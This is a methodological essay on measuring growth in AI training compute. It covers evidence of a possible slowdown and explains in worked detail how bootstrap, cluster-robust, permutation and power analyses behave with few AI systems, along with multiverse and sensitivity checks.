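OpenAI could also train a model with less compute by doing more post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, as for post-training, which refines their behaviour. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI's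 total research and development compute probably still grew, since projected spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Whether growth slowed up to early 2025 depends on which models are included. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 used 4.6e26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25, according to Epoch AI. Compute for the largest training run overall grew about 5x per year, in line with the trend, while compute for OpenAI's largest run grew 1.8x per year. Most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of under 1.6x per year.

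The OpenAI figure is sensitive to the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used an illustrative pretraining cost of about $200 million for the model. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, that would pay for 2e26 FLOP, which would raise OpenAI's estimated growth rate to 3.2x per year.

The data end in mid-2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, released in July 2025 with about 5e26 FLOP. Growth at 5x per year would have brought the largest run to about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. No published estimate is that high, which could mean that growth has slowed or that developers disclose less. Benchmark scores cannot supply the missing estimates, because Epoch AI does not use them to infer the compute of reasoning models. Its benchmark-based estimates for older models were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in the last point of an 18-month comparison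 would make 5x growth per year look like 3x or 8.5x.

The dashboard rate of 5x per year since 2020 cannot show whether growth has changed either. Suppose frontier systems appear at even intervals for six years, and growth falls from 5x to 2.5x per year for the last 18 months. A single trend line fitted to all the systems still gives 4.5x per year, which is inside the published interval of 4x to 6x.

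Testing for a kink in the trend would not do much better. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.05 OOM per year for the single slope. With the same evenly spaced systems, the estimated change in slope over the last 18 months would have a standard error about six times as large, or 0.33. A drop in growth from 5x to 2.5x per year would change the slope by only 0.30, which is less than one standard error. Even a complete halt in growth would change it by only about two standard errors, and searching for the break date would further raise the threshold for statistical significance.

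Year-on-year comparisons are even less reliable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states, reports that the median compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. It treats the first figure as exceptional and uses 1.35x as its growth rate. Over both years, growth averaged 8x per year. Epoch AI's data include few small systems from 2024, which could have raised that year's median, making the first increase too large and the second too small.

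One way to test for a change in the growth rate is to count the models above a compute threshold, which avoids fitting a slope to the last few months of data. Epoch AI extrapolated earlier trends and expected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. As with a low compute record, a low count could mean either that growth slowed or that some models are missing because their compute hasn't been estimated.

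Growth may slow for two reasons. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Larger runs also need larger data centres, which take longer to build. xAI built its 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in 122 days, but sites ten times as large usually take years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

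The counterargument is that the savings from post-training were temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further scaling would have to raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a reliable compute figure for it would test the argument more directly than another regression on the older models.

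The newest evidence is about prediction error rather than compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits a two-segment line to the results for 13 of these models. The error on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The later segment covers at most nine months, so its slope is open to the same doubts as any short final segment. Larger training runs would reduce the error, but better data or algorithms would too. The error could therefore have fallen faster even if compute grew more slowly.

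## How bootstrap intervals behave with few systems

Many of the intervals quoted so far come from the bootstrap, often with small samples, such as 13 game-playing systems or 7 record-setters. The bootstrap still relies on assumptions, and its intervals are usually too narrow when there are few systems.

### Resampling seven systems

Suppose a dataset contains one system a year for seven years. The numbers are invented.

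| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| log10 FLOP | 19.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Residual | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The fitted line rises by 0.70 OOM per year, or 5.0x. The basic bootstrap draws systems with replacement, keeping each system's date and compute together, and refits the line to each resample.

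Here are three possible resamples:

| Systems drawn | Σ(t − t̄)² | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28 | 0.70 | 5.0x |
| A, A, C, D, F, F, G | 36 | 0.81 | 6.5x |
| B, B, C, E, E, E, F | 16 | 0.52 | 3.3x |
| E, E, F, F, F, G, G | 4 | 0.95 | 8.9x |

The last resample covers only three years, and its slope depends only on the difference between E and G. A resample contains 4.6 of the seven systems on average.

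The resampled slopes centre on 0.70, whatever the true growth rate is. Hesterberg (2014) stresses in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that bootstrapping measures the accuracy of an estimate but does not improve it.

If order is ignored, n systems have (2n − 1)! / [n! × (n − 1)!] distinct resamples, which is 1,716 for seven systems but only 126 for five. Five of those 126 contain a single system repeated, so they have no slope to calculate. With five systems, nearly 10% of random resamples contain at most two different systems, and a line through two points fits perfectly however noisy the data are.

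More repetitions reduce the noise from the random draws, but not the uncertainty from having only seven systems. With 1,000 repetitions, about 25 slopes should lie below the lower end of a 95% interval, but by chance the computed end could easily fall between the 1.5th and 3.5th percentiles. With 10,000, which Hesterberg recommends when accuracy matters, that range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 2.8.

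### Other ways to resample

The residual bootstrap keeps the seven dates fixed, draws residuals with replacement, and adds them to the fitted line. If system A gets B's residual, its new value is 19.9 + 0.6 = 20.5. One full set of draws (0.6, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6, −0.7, −0.2, 0.4) gives a slope of 0.68.

Keeping the dates fixed avoids resamples that cover only a few years. It also helps when the regression includes a rare group. If 2 of 30 systems are Chinese, 13% of resamples drawn by system contain neither, so the analyst cannot estimate a coefficient for China from them. Hesterberg warns that resampling observations can be "just plain dangerous" in such regressions, because software may return very noisy estimates without warning when only one or two members of the group remain.

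The wild bootstrap keeps each residual with its own system but randomly flips its sign. Flipping the residuals of B and E raises the slope to 0.84. Seven systems have only 2^7 = 128 sign patterns, so the analyst can try them all.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole developers, with all their systems. The time-series block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive releases, which keeps systems released close together in the same block. Some economists call the cluster version a "block bootstrap", so it is worth checking what a study resampled.

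| Method | What the analyst redraws | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Dates and compute together | Systems are independent; scatter may change over time |
| Residual | Residuals from any system | The line has the right shape; systems are independent and scatter equally at all dates |
| Wild | The sign of each residual | The line has the right shape; systems are independent; scatter may change over time |
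| Cluster | Whole developers | Developers are independent, numerous and fairly similar |
| Block | Runs of consecutive releases | Dependence fades with time; there are many blocks |

### Three kinds of interval

A percentile interval covers the middle of the resampled slopes, so a 95% interval runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile. This works well if the resampled slopes scatter around the original estimate in the same way that estimates scatter around the true value, with little bias or skewness.

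The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses different percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. It reads off the slopes at

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a·(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ converts a standard normal value into a probability, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The value z₀ is zero if half the resampled slopes are below the original, and a measures how the spread changes with the true slope. Analysts usually calculate a by refitting the line without each system in turn. For the seven systems, a is about 0.01. If z₀ is zero, the interval runs from the 2.7th to the 97.7th percentile, almost the same as before. BCa has no correction for a small sample, as Hesterberg points out.

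The bootstrap-t interval also calculates a standard error in every resample. With stars marking values from the resample, it records

t* = (b* − b) / SE*

and then reports

b − q₀.₉₇₅ × SE to b − q₀.₀₂₅ × SE

where q₀.₉₇₅ and q₀.₀₂₅ are percentiles of t*. The analyst thereby builds a replacement for the textbook t table from the data. The method assumes that the distribution of t* resembles that of the real t statistic. It also needs a usable standard error each time, which is a problem when resampling systems. With seven systems, about 8% of resamples contain three or fewer different ones, so SE* can be close to zero and t* enormous. Resampling residuals makes this less likely.

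### Why percentile intervals are too narrow

The residual bootstrap treats the observed residuals as if they were the full range of possible errors. Their variance is the sum of squared errors divided by n. But a fitted line passes closer to the data than the true line does, so the usual formula divides by n − 2, one for the intercept and one for the slope. For the seven systems, the sum of squared errors is 1.66, and the two standard errors are

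√(1.66 / 7 / 28) = 0.092 and √(1.66 / 5 / 28) = 0.109

The bootstrap standard error is √(5/7), or 0.85, times what it should be. Hesterberg gives the general factor as √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of systems and p is the number of coefficients. In a regression with 30 systems and 13 coefficients, like the earlier example with 12 developers, the bootstrap standard error would be 25% too small.

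The percentile interval also fails to account for uncertainty in the estimated scatter. If the resampled slopes are roughly normal, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. With seven systems, it should extend 2.57, based on the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Together, the two errors make the percentile interval only 64% as wide as it should be.

| Method, seven systems | 95% interval for the slope | Growth per year |
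|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t interval | 0.42 to 0.98 | 2.6x to 9.5x |
| Residual bootstrap, percentile (normal approximation) | 0.52 to 0.88 | 3.3x to 7.6x |
| Wild bootstrap, percentile (all 128 patterns) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 3.5x to 7.1x |

Even the most extreme wild-bootstrap slopes, 0.52 and 0.88, are well inside the t interval.

The next table gives the actual coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval from the residual bootstrap, assuming normal errors and roughly normal resampled slopes.

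| Systems | Width relative to t interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 77% |
| 7 | 64% | 84% |
| 10 | 76% | 88% |
| 13 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 89% | 92% |
| 50 | 96% | 94% |

Hesterberg's calculations for a simple average show the same pattern, with coverage of about 85% for 5 observations, 90% for 10 and 93% for 20. Coverage is slightly lower for slopes because fitting a line means estimating one more coefficient than an average requires.

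*On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) shows that, for the average of normal data, a parametric bootstrap interval always has a shorter expected length than the standard z-interval with the same stated confidence. The paper calls it illogical to conclude from this that the bootstrap interval is better.

Resampling whole systems has no equally simple correction, and when there are few resamples, a wide interval is no more trustworthy than a narrow one. Resamples that cover a short period can produce extreme slopes and widen the interval, which may be why Epoch AI's interval for the five flagship GPT models runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

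Sevilla and colleagues used seven systems to estimate a doubling time of 3.0 months for large-scale models between September 2015 and December 2017, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5 months. If that interval were too narrow by the same proportion as the one in the invented example, the corrected interval would be about 1.8 to 3.9 months. This is only a rough guide, because they may have resampled differently.

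#### Simulations of coverage

Hesterberg compared the methods on samples drawn from known distributions, using 10,000 samples for most sample sizes and 10,000 resamples of each sample. For averages of normal data, percentile intervals missed the true value too often in small samples, while bootstrap-t intervals did extremely well.

Skewed data were much harder. Hesterberg drew samples from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, and found how many observations each method needed to bring its miss rate on each side within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap-t needed 101, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary t interval 4,815. Even so, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34. Hesterberg calls it "backward" to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones.

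Those sample sizes are probably larger than a compute trend needs. Log compute has a longer tail below the trend line than above it, but the effect of this skewness on the slope largely cancels if release dates are symmetric around their average, because early low outliers make the line steeper and late ones make it flatter. The cancellation is weaker when most systems are recent.

One remedy is to use more extreme percentiles, which Hesterberg calls the expanded percentile interval. For a slope fitted to seven systems, the same reasoning gives the 0.12th and 99.88th percentiles. With 1,000 repetitions, only about one slope would lie beyond each end, so this needs at least 10,000. For a single straight line through independent systems, the ordinary t interval is simpler and serves the same purpose. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a break date.

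### Doubling times below zero

For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 4.5 months with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5. The negative number comes from converting slopes to doubling times, which means dividing 3.61 by the slope to get months:

| Slope, OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3 months |
| 0.8 | 4.5 months |
| 0.1 | 36 months |
| 0.01 | 361 months |
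| −0.01 | −361 months |
| −0.88 | −4.1 months |

As growth slows to zero, the doubling time rises without limit. If compute falls slightly, the doubling time jumps to a large negative number, which represents a halving time. The interval for the slope runs from 0.0 to 1.1, so some resamples had negative slopes.

Sorting by doubling time also puts the resamples in the wrong order. Slight declines come first, then steep declines, then the fastest growth and finally the slowest. The resulting interval includes a doubling time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast growth. It leaves out a doubling time of 100 months, even though the equivalent growth rate of 1.09x per year is well within the slope interval.

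The slope has no such jump at zero. Its interval corresponds to growth of 1x to 13x per year, or a doubling time of at least 3.3 months with no upper limit. Analysts should therefore calculate the interval for the slope and convert it to doubling times only when both ends are clearly positive.

The same paper's result for nine record-setters, which excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, has a different problem. The paper gives a median doubling time of 7.6 months and an interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months, so the upper end is below the median. The order of the resamples cannot be the cause, because all the slopes in that interval are positive. The lower end of the slope is 0.3 OOM per year, which could be rounded from anything between 0.25 and 0.35. That corresponds to a doubling time of about 10 to 14 months, so the upper end of 7.1 is almost certainly a misprint.

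### Models that share a developer

The methods that redraw systems, residuals or signs one at a time assume that residuals are independent across systems. This is doubtful for models from one developer, which may share a budget, a computing cluster and a research strategy. Models in one family also share an architecture and training data, and several may be variants of a single training run.

*Cluster-robust* methods allow any pattern of dependence within a group but assume independence between groups. To see how much dependence can matter, consider developers with M systems each. A system's contribution to the slope is its residual multiplied by the distance of its date from the average. If these contributions have a correlation of ρ within developers, the true variance of the slope exceeds the usual estimate by a factor of

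1 + (M − 1)·ρ

With six developers, five systems per developer and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 30 systems give a slope estimate about as precise as 17 independent systems would.

The value of ρ depends on dates as well as residuals. If a developer is always above the line but releases models throughout the period, its early and late models have opposite effects on the slope, which tend to cancel. If a developer is above the line and active only in recent years, each of its models makes the line steeper. Dependence therefore matters most when different developers dominate different years.

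The invented data illustrate how the cluster bootstrap behaves with few groups. Suppose one developer made A, D and G, a second made B and E, and a third made C and F. Drawing three developers with replacement gives 27 equally likely outcomes. The smallest slope, 0.27, comes from drawing the second developer three times, and the largest, 1.03, from drawing the third three times. Each has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. Since that is more than the 2.5% cut from each tail, the 95% percentile interval runs from the smallest slope to the largest, or 1.8x to 10.8x per year. The 93% and 99% intervals would be the same.

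#### A test with 100 to 200 families

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, account directly for dependence among models in the same family. They give each family a set of unobserved abilities that its models share, and relate benchmark scores to those abilities, model size and training data. They tested their 95% intervals on simulated data with 100 to 200 families of one to eight models each. The intervals are asymptotic, meaning their formula becomes exact as the number of families grows, so the results do not measure how well the bootstrap works.

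Coverage was between 91% and 100% for the coefficients on model features such as size and data, but lower for other parameters. For one benchmark's intercept, it fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. This decline suggests a small bias that persists as more data narrow the interval. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model's greater computational complexity may be responsible.

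Real data could be harder, because the simulations used the same model that Cai and colleagues then fitted. In their real dataset, they count a fine-tuned model and its base model as separate families, so they treat dozens of adaptations of Llama 3 as independent groups.

### Why four developers are too few

Standard cluster-robust errors estimate the variance from differences between groups, so the number of groups matters more than the number of systems. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) found in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that the usual tests can reject true hypotheses too often with 5 to 30 groups. Their cluster version of the bootstrap-t lowered rejection rates of 10% to the intended 5%.

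When systems are grouped by developer, there is no minimum number of groups that guarantees reliable intervals. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) reports that standard methods can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. The main problem is large differences between groups, especially in size. In one simulation with 201 groups, half the observations belonged to a single group, and tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis nearly half the time. The paper also notes that 5 large groups and 15 tiny ones behave like only about 5 groups. Compute data are often similarly uneven, with many models from a few companies and one model from each of many other developers.

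A common correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with one from the t distribution, using one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. With four developers, as in Whitfill and Wu's study of compute and labour, the multiplier is 3.18. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that this correction is often still not enough.

The standard error can fail completely for a variable that is nonzero in only one group. Least squares makes that group's residuals add up to zero, so the formula gives almost no uncertainty there. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. This happens when a regression has a separate intercept for one developer and clusters errors by developer. The standard errors of the developer effects in Mertens and colleagues are therefore unreliable, but the problem does not affect the standard error for compute.

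#### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the restricted wild cluster bootstrap for almost every regression with clustered data. To test a hypothesis such as growth of 4x per year, the analyst fits the line with its slope fixed at that rate. The analyst then creates new datasets by flipping the signs of all of a developer's residuals together, and counts how many of these datasets give a more extreme t statistic than the real data. The confidence interval contains every growth rate that this test does not reject. Unlike resampling whole developers, this method keeps each developer's dates and number of systems the same in every new dataset.

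With four developers there are only 2^4 = 16 sign patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the t statistic unchanged, so at least two patterns give a statistic as large as the original data's. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 12.5%, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. A test at that level needs at least six developers.

Matthew Webb proposed drawing each multiplier from six values instead of two, which gives 6^4 = 1,296 patterns for four developers. This allows smaller p-values, but the evidence still comes from four companies. Earlier work by MacKinnon and Webb also found that when a variable is nonzero in very few groups, the restricted version of the bootstrap may almost never reject the null hypothesis, even when it is false.

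A simple check is to refit the regression without each developer in turn. In the invented example, the three slopes are 0.67, 0.78 and 0.63. The cluster jackknife turns them into a standard error:

SE² = (G − 1)/G × Σ (slope without developer g − full slope)²

Here G is the number of developers. The standard error is 0.093, and the multiplier from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom is 4.30, so the 95% jackknife interval runs from 2.0x to 12.5x per year. On the log scale, it is 2.7 times as wide as the wild-bootstrap interval of 3.5x to 7.1x, which treats the seven systems as independent. Most of the difference comes from the larger multiplier. Even the ordinary t interval, which also treats the systems as independent, is 30% narrower than the jackknife interval.

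### Choosing the frontier again in each resample

A running top N adds another source of uncertainty, because the data determine which models enter the regression. If an analyst picks the top 10 once and resamples only those models, the bootstrap ignores uncertainty about the selection. In a sample without one of the very large models, a smaller model would have qualified. The analyst should therefore resample the full dataset and apply the top-N rule again each time, just as a search for a break date must be repeated in each resample. Epoch AI's 2024 article reports 1,000 resamples but does not specify whether the models were ranked again in each one.

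Duplicates complicate the new ranking. If a resample contains GPT-4 three times, the copies can take three of the ten places. In a large dataset, each model has about a 63% chance of appearing in a resample, so the ten places hold only about six different models. Removing duplicates before ranking makes the cutoff lower than in the real data, because finding ten different models means going down to about 16th place in the original ranking. An analyst can run both versions and see whether the interval changes.

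Neither version of the bootstrap can draw a model larger than the largest in the dataset. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails for the maximum of a sample. In about 63% of resamples the maximum equals the original maximum, and in the rest it is lower. Each record-setter is the maximum of the sample up to its date, so bootstrap intervals for record-setters are especially unreliable. A larger N reduces the dependence on single models but does not remove it.

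### Adding noise to the compute estimates

Sevilla and colleagues also tried to allow for errors in the compute estimates. In each of 1,000 resamples, they multiplied every estimate by its own random number between one half and two, drawn evenly on a log scale so that halving and doubling were equally likely. They chose a factor of two because estimates from two different methods had differed by about that much for a few papers.

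This noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, notable models scatter by about 1.8 OOM around their trend, so noise of this size would widen the interval by only about 0.5%. Adding the noise also counts some errors twice, because any independent errors in the original estimates are already part of the scatter that the bootstrap resamples.

Errors that many estimates share are more serious than independent noise. Suppose the figures for E, F and G in the invented data are all twice the true values because they rely on the same wrong assumption about utilisation. Correct values would give a slope of 0.64 instead of 0.70, or growth of 4.3x per year instead of 5.0x. Independent noise rarely moves all three estimates in the same direction by that much. With 100 times as many systems spread over the same dates, its effect on the slope would fall to a tenth, but the shared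 error would bias the slope by as much as before.

An analyst can include shared errors by drawing one multiplier in each repetition for all estimates that depend on the same assumption. The multiplier can change with release date if the assumption may become less accurate over time. The range should also reflect how uncertain each estimate is. A factor of two is reasonable for a well-documented model, but Epoch AI's "Speculative" grade allows for a factor of 31, and Epoch AI later changed its estimate for AlphaGo Zero by a factor of more than 300.

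## Telling a real difference from sampling variation

Readers often compare two growth rates by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The rates very probably differ if the intervals are sound and don't overlap. But rates with overlapping intervals may still differ significantly, so an analyst has to test the difference itself.

### The interval for a difference

Two 95% intervals overlap whenever the slopes are less than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂) apart, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors. But chance rarely pushes one slope far up and the other far down at the same time, so the difference is less uncertain than that sum suggests. For two groups with no systems in common, its 95% interval is

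b₁ − b₂ ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When two estimates have equal standard errors, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9. As a rule of thumb, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a p-value of about 0.01 when two 95% intervals just touch, and 0.05 when they overlap by about half of one interval's margin of error.

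In the 2022 estimates by Sevilla and colleagues, compute grew 5.7x per year for language systems (95% interval 3.8x to 7.6x) and 3.4x per year for the "other" domains (2.8x to 4.2x). These intervals overlap between 3.8x and 4.2x. But the slopes differ by 0.22 orders of magnitude per year, with a standard error of 0.09, so the interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.40 and excludes zero. The p-value is about 0.012. However, this is the most extreme of six possible pairs. A simple and cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by six, which gives 0.07.

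The formula does not apply when the groups share systems. Most frontier models are also notable models, for instance, so an error in GPT-4's compute estimate moves both trends the same way. The variance of the difference is SE₁² + SE₂² minus twice the covariance. The easiest way to account for this is to refit both trends to each bootstrap resample and record the difference.

### A permutation test

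A permutation test can compare two slopes without a formula for the standard error. In the simplest version, the analyst shuffles the group labels among the systems, refits both slopes and records the difference, then repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the original data as one of them, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the idea to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four each way, which can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. Someone guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70. Eight AI systems can also be assigned to two labelled groups of four in 70 ways. Swapping the two labels only reverses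 the sign of the difference, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. With three systems per group it is 10%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

The test is exact, even in tiny samples, if the systems are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the labels would not change the distribution of the data if the null hypothesis were true. Equal slopes alone do not guarantee this. Chinese language models were trained with roughly an eighth of the compute of others from the same date, so shuffling country labels would mix two levels even if both groups grew at the same rate. An analyst who wants to test only the slopes can shuffle residuals instead:

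1. Fit parallel lines, with a separate intercept for each group and one shared slope, and keep the residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals among all the systems and add them back to the parallel lines.
3. Fit a separate slope to each group and divide the difference by its standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the one from the real data.

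This version is only approximately valid. According to *Residual permutation test for regression coefficient testing* (2022), Freedman and Lane proposed tests of this kind in 1983 and proved that they have the right error rate in large samples.

Dividing by the standard error in step 3 matters when one group scatters more than the other. Suppose 13 systems scatter by 1.5 OOM around their trend and 36 systems scatter by 0.7, with release dates equally spread out. Shuffling gives both groups the same mixture of residuals, so the small group looks less noisy than it is. A test based on the raw difference would then reject equal slopes about 15% of the time when they are equal, instead of the intended 5%. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that dividing by a suitable standard error brings this rate back to 5% in large samples and keeps the test exact when the systems are exchangeable.

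A permutation test does not correct for dependence between systems. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) reports that without exchangeability, permutation tests on time-ordered data are invalid unless strict conditions hold. An analyst comparing two countries should therefore reassign each developer's models between them as a block. If each country had four developers, there would be 70 possible labellings, however many models the developers had released.

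### How many systems a comparison needs

A test can also fail to find a difference because the sample is too small. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (V × D²)

systems. Here σ is the scatter around the trend, D is the difference between the slopes and V is the variance of the release dates, which is L²/12 if releases are spread evenly over L years.

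Growth of 4x and 5x per year differ by log10(5/4) = 0.097 OOM per year. With a scatter of 0.5 OOM and four years of releases, V is 1.33 and

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / (1.33 × 0.0094) ≈ 310

Telling 3x from 5x is easier, because the gap is 0.222 OOM per year. It takes about 60 systems per group.

A scatter of 0.5 OOM is optimistic. The prediction errors in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis imply a scatter of about 0.73 OOM for top-10 models excluding the AlphaGo systems, and 1.8 OOM for all notable models.

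| Scatter around the trend | Systems per group, 4x against 5x | Systems per group, 3x against 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 310 | 60 |
| 0.73 OOM (top-10 models) | 660 | 130 |
| 1.8 OOM (all notable models) | 4,100 | 780 |

Epoch AI's whole database has only 1,429 compute estimates. No comparison of two groups of notable models over four years can distinguish 4x growth from 5x, and collecting more data will not change that soon. Lengthening the period helps more than adding systems, because the number of systems required falls with the square of the period's length. Doubling the period from four years to eight cuts the requirement from 310 systems to 78. Dependence among models from the same developer raises the requirement.

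The same formula gives the smallest difference that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. With 25 top-10 models per group over four years, that difference is 0.5 OOM per year, such as between growth of 5x and 1.6x per year. Two such groups can therefore have very different growth rates and still show "no significant difference".

Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the difference. With 30 systems per group and a scatter of 0.5 OOM, a study comparing true growth rates of 4x and 5x per year has 14% power. The estimated gap is significant only if it is at least 0.22 OOM per year, more than twice the true gap. Anyone who reads only the significant studies would conclude that the faster group's yearly growth factor is at least 1.66 times the slower group's, when the true ratio is 1.25.

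### Trying many specifications

A p-value of 0.05 has its usual meaning if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. But an analyst estimating a compute trend might consider three rules for choosing frontier models, include or exclude AlphaGo, start in any of four years, fit a straight or a kinked line, keep or drop imputed compute values, and add one of four sets of factors. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 384 specifications. Reporting the most significant result raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, as it does in a search over break dates.

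This is a problem even when the analyst runs only one of the 384, if a different dataset would have led them to choose another.

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed repeating an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. They demonstrated this on a psychology study which reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012. Processing the raw data meant deciding which cycle days count as fertile, how to estimate a woman's next period, who counts as single and whom to exclude. These choices could be combined in 180 ways, but 60 of the combinations were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, and the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. If there were no effect, about 6 of the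 120 would be significant on average.

A specification curve extends this to the choice of statistical model. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out three steps:

1. List every specification that is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Estimate them all, plot the results in order of size and mark under each one which choices produced it.
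3. Test whether the results as a whole could have come from data with no effect.

The main example in "Specification Curve Analysis" is the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The paper identifies 1,728 reasonable specifications. Their estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant in that direction. The joint test shuffles the names among the hurricanes, reruns all 1,728 specifications, and repeats this many times. Shuffling preserves the dependence between specifications, so the test accounts for it. Release dates and countries are not assigned at random, so an analyst of compute trends would normally use a bootstrap instead. Compute has clearly grown, so a joint test of the null hypothesis of zero growth would add little, but a test of equal growth in two groups could be informative.

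#### Counting specifications

Epoch AI's 2024 fits for frontier compute illustrate how a specification curve can both inform and mislead. The six fits for top-10 models give growth of 3.3x, 4.2x, 4.4x, 4.8x, 5.3x and 5.3x per year, with a median of 4.6x. Marks under the curve would show that the two highest values come from straight-line fits, while the other four come from fits that allow a break in the trend.

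Epoch AI also fitted a straight line to the top 5, the top 6 and so on up to the top 20. Adding the other 15 of those fits raises the median to 5.3x, even though the growth of compute hasn't changed and the new fits mostly use the same models as before. An analyst could lower the median again by adding 15 slightly different kinked fits.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, borrowing the term from a survey of ways to plot such results. Readers tend to believe whatever most specifications show, but the specifications may not be equally likely to be right, and heavily overlapping ones make the result look more certain than it is. Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 paper. The three now describe the method mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism, and they urge researchers not to take it too seriously as a way to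 draw conclusions.

They also point out that a multiverse exaggerates uncertainty when its specifications estimate different quantities. The six fits above do this. A straight line estimates average growth since 2010, and a kinked line's last segment estimates growth since about 2018. Both estimates could be right, so the spread from 3.3x to 5.3x is partly a difference in what is being estimated. It would be better to draw a separate curve for each quantity, and to weight the specifications within each curve by how well justified they are. Specifications that use AlphaGo Zero's old, much higher compute figure should get little weight, however many of them there are.

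### How strong an omitted factor would have to be

No set of specifications can include a factor that nobody has measured. To work out how strong such a factor would have to be to matter, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the omitted-variable formula in terms of shares of variation:

change in slope = SE × √df × √( R_C × R_t / (1 − R_t) )

SE is the slope's standard error and df is the regression's degrees of freedom. R_t is the share of the variation in release dates that the missing factor would explain. R_C is the share of the variation in compute left after accounting for date that the missing factor would explain.

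The regression on 428 notable models gives growth of 4.7x per year, or 0.67 OOM. Its standard error is about 0.025 and it has 426 degrees of freedom, so SE × √df is about 0.52. Lowering the estimate to 4x would take a change of 0.07 OOM per year, which requires R_C and R_t to be about 13% each if they are equal. Cinelli and Hazlett call this number the robustness value. The robustness value for growth of zero is about 70%, so no plausible factor could explain away the growth, but a fairly modest one could lower the estimate from 4.7x to 4x.

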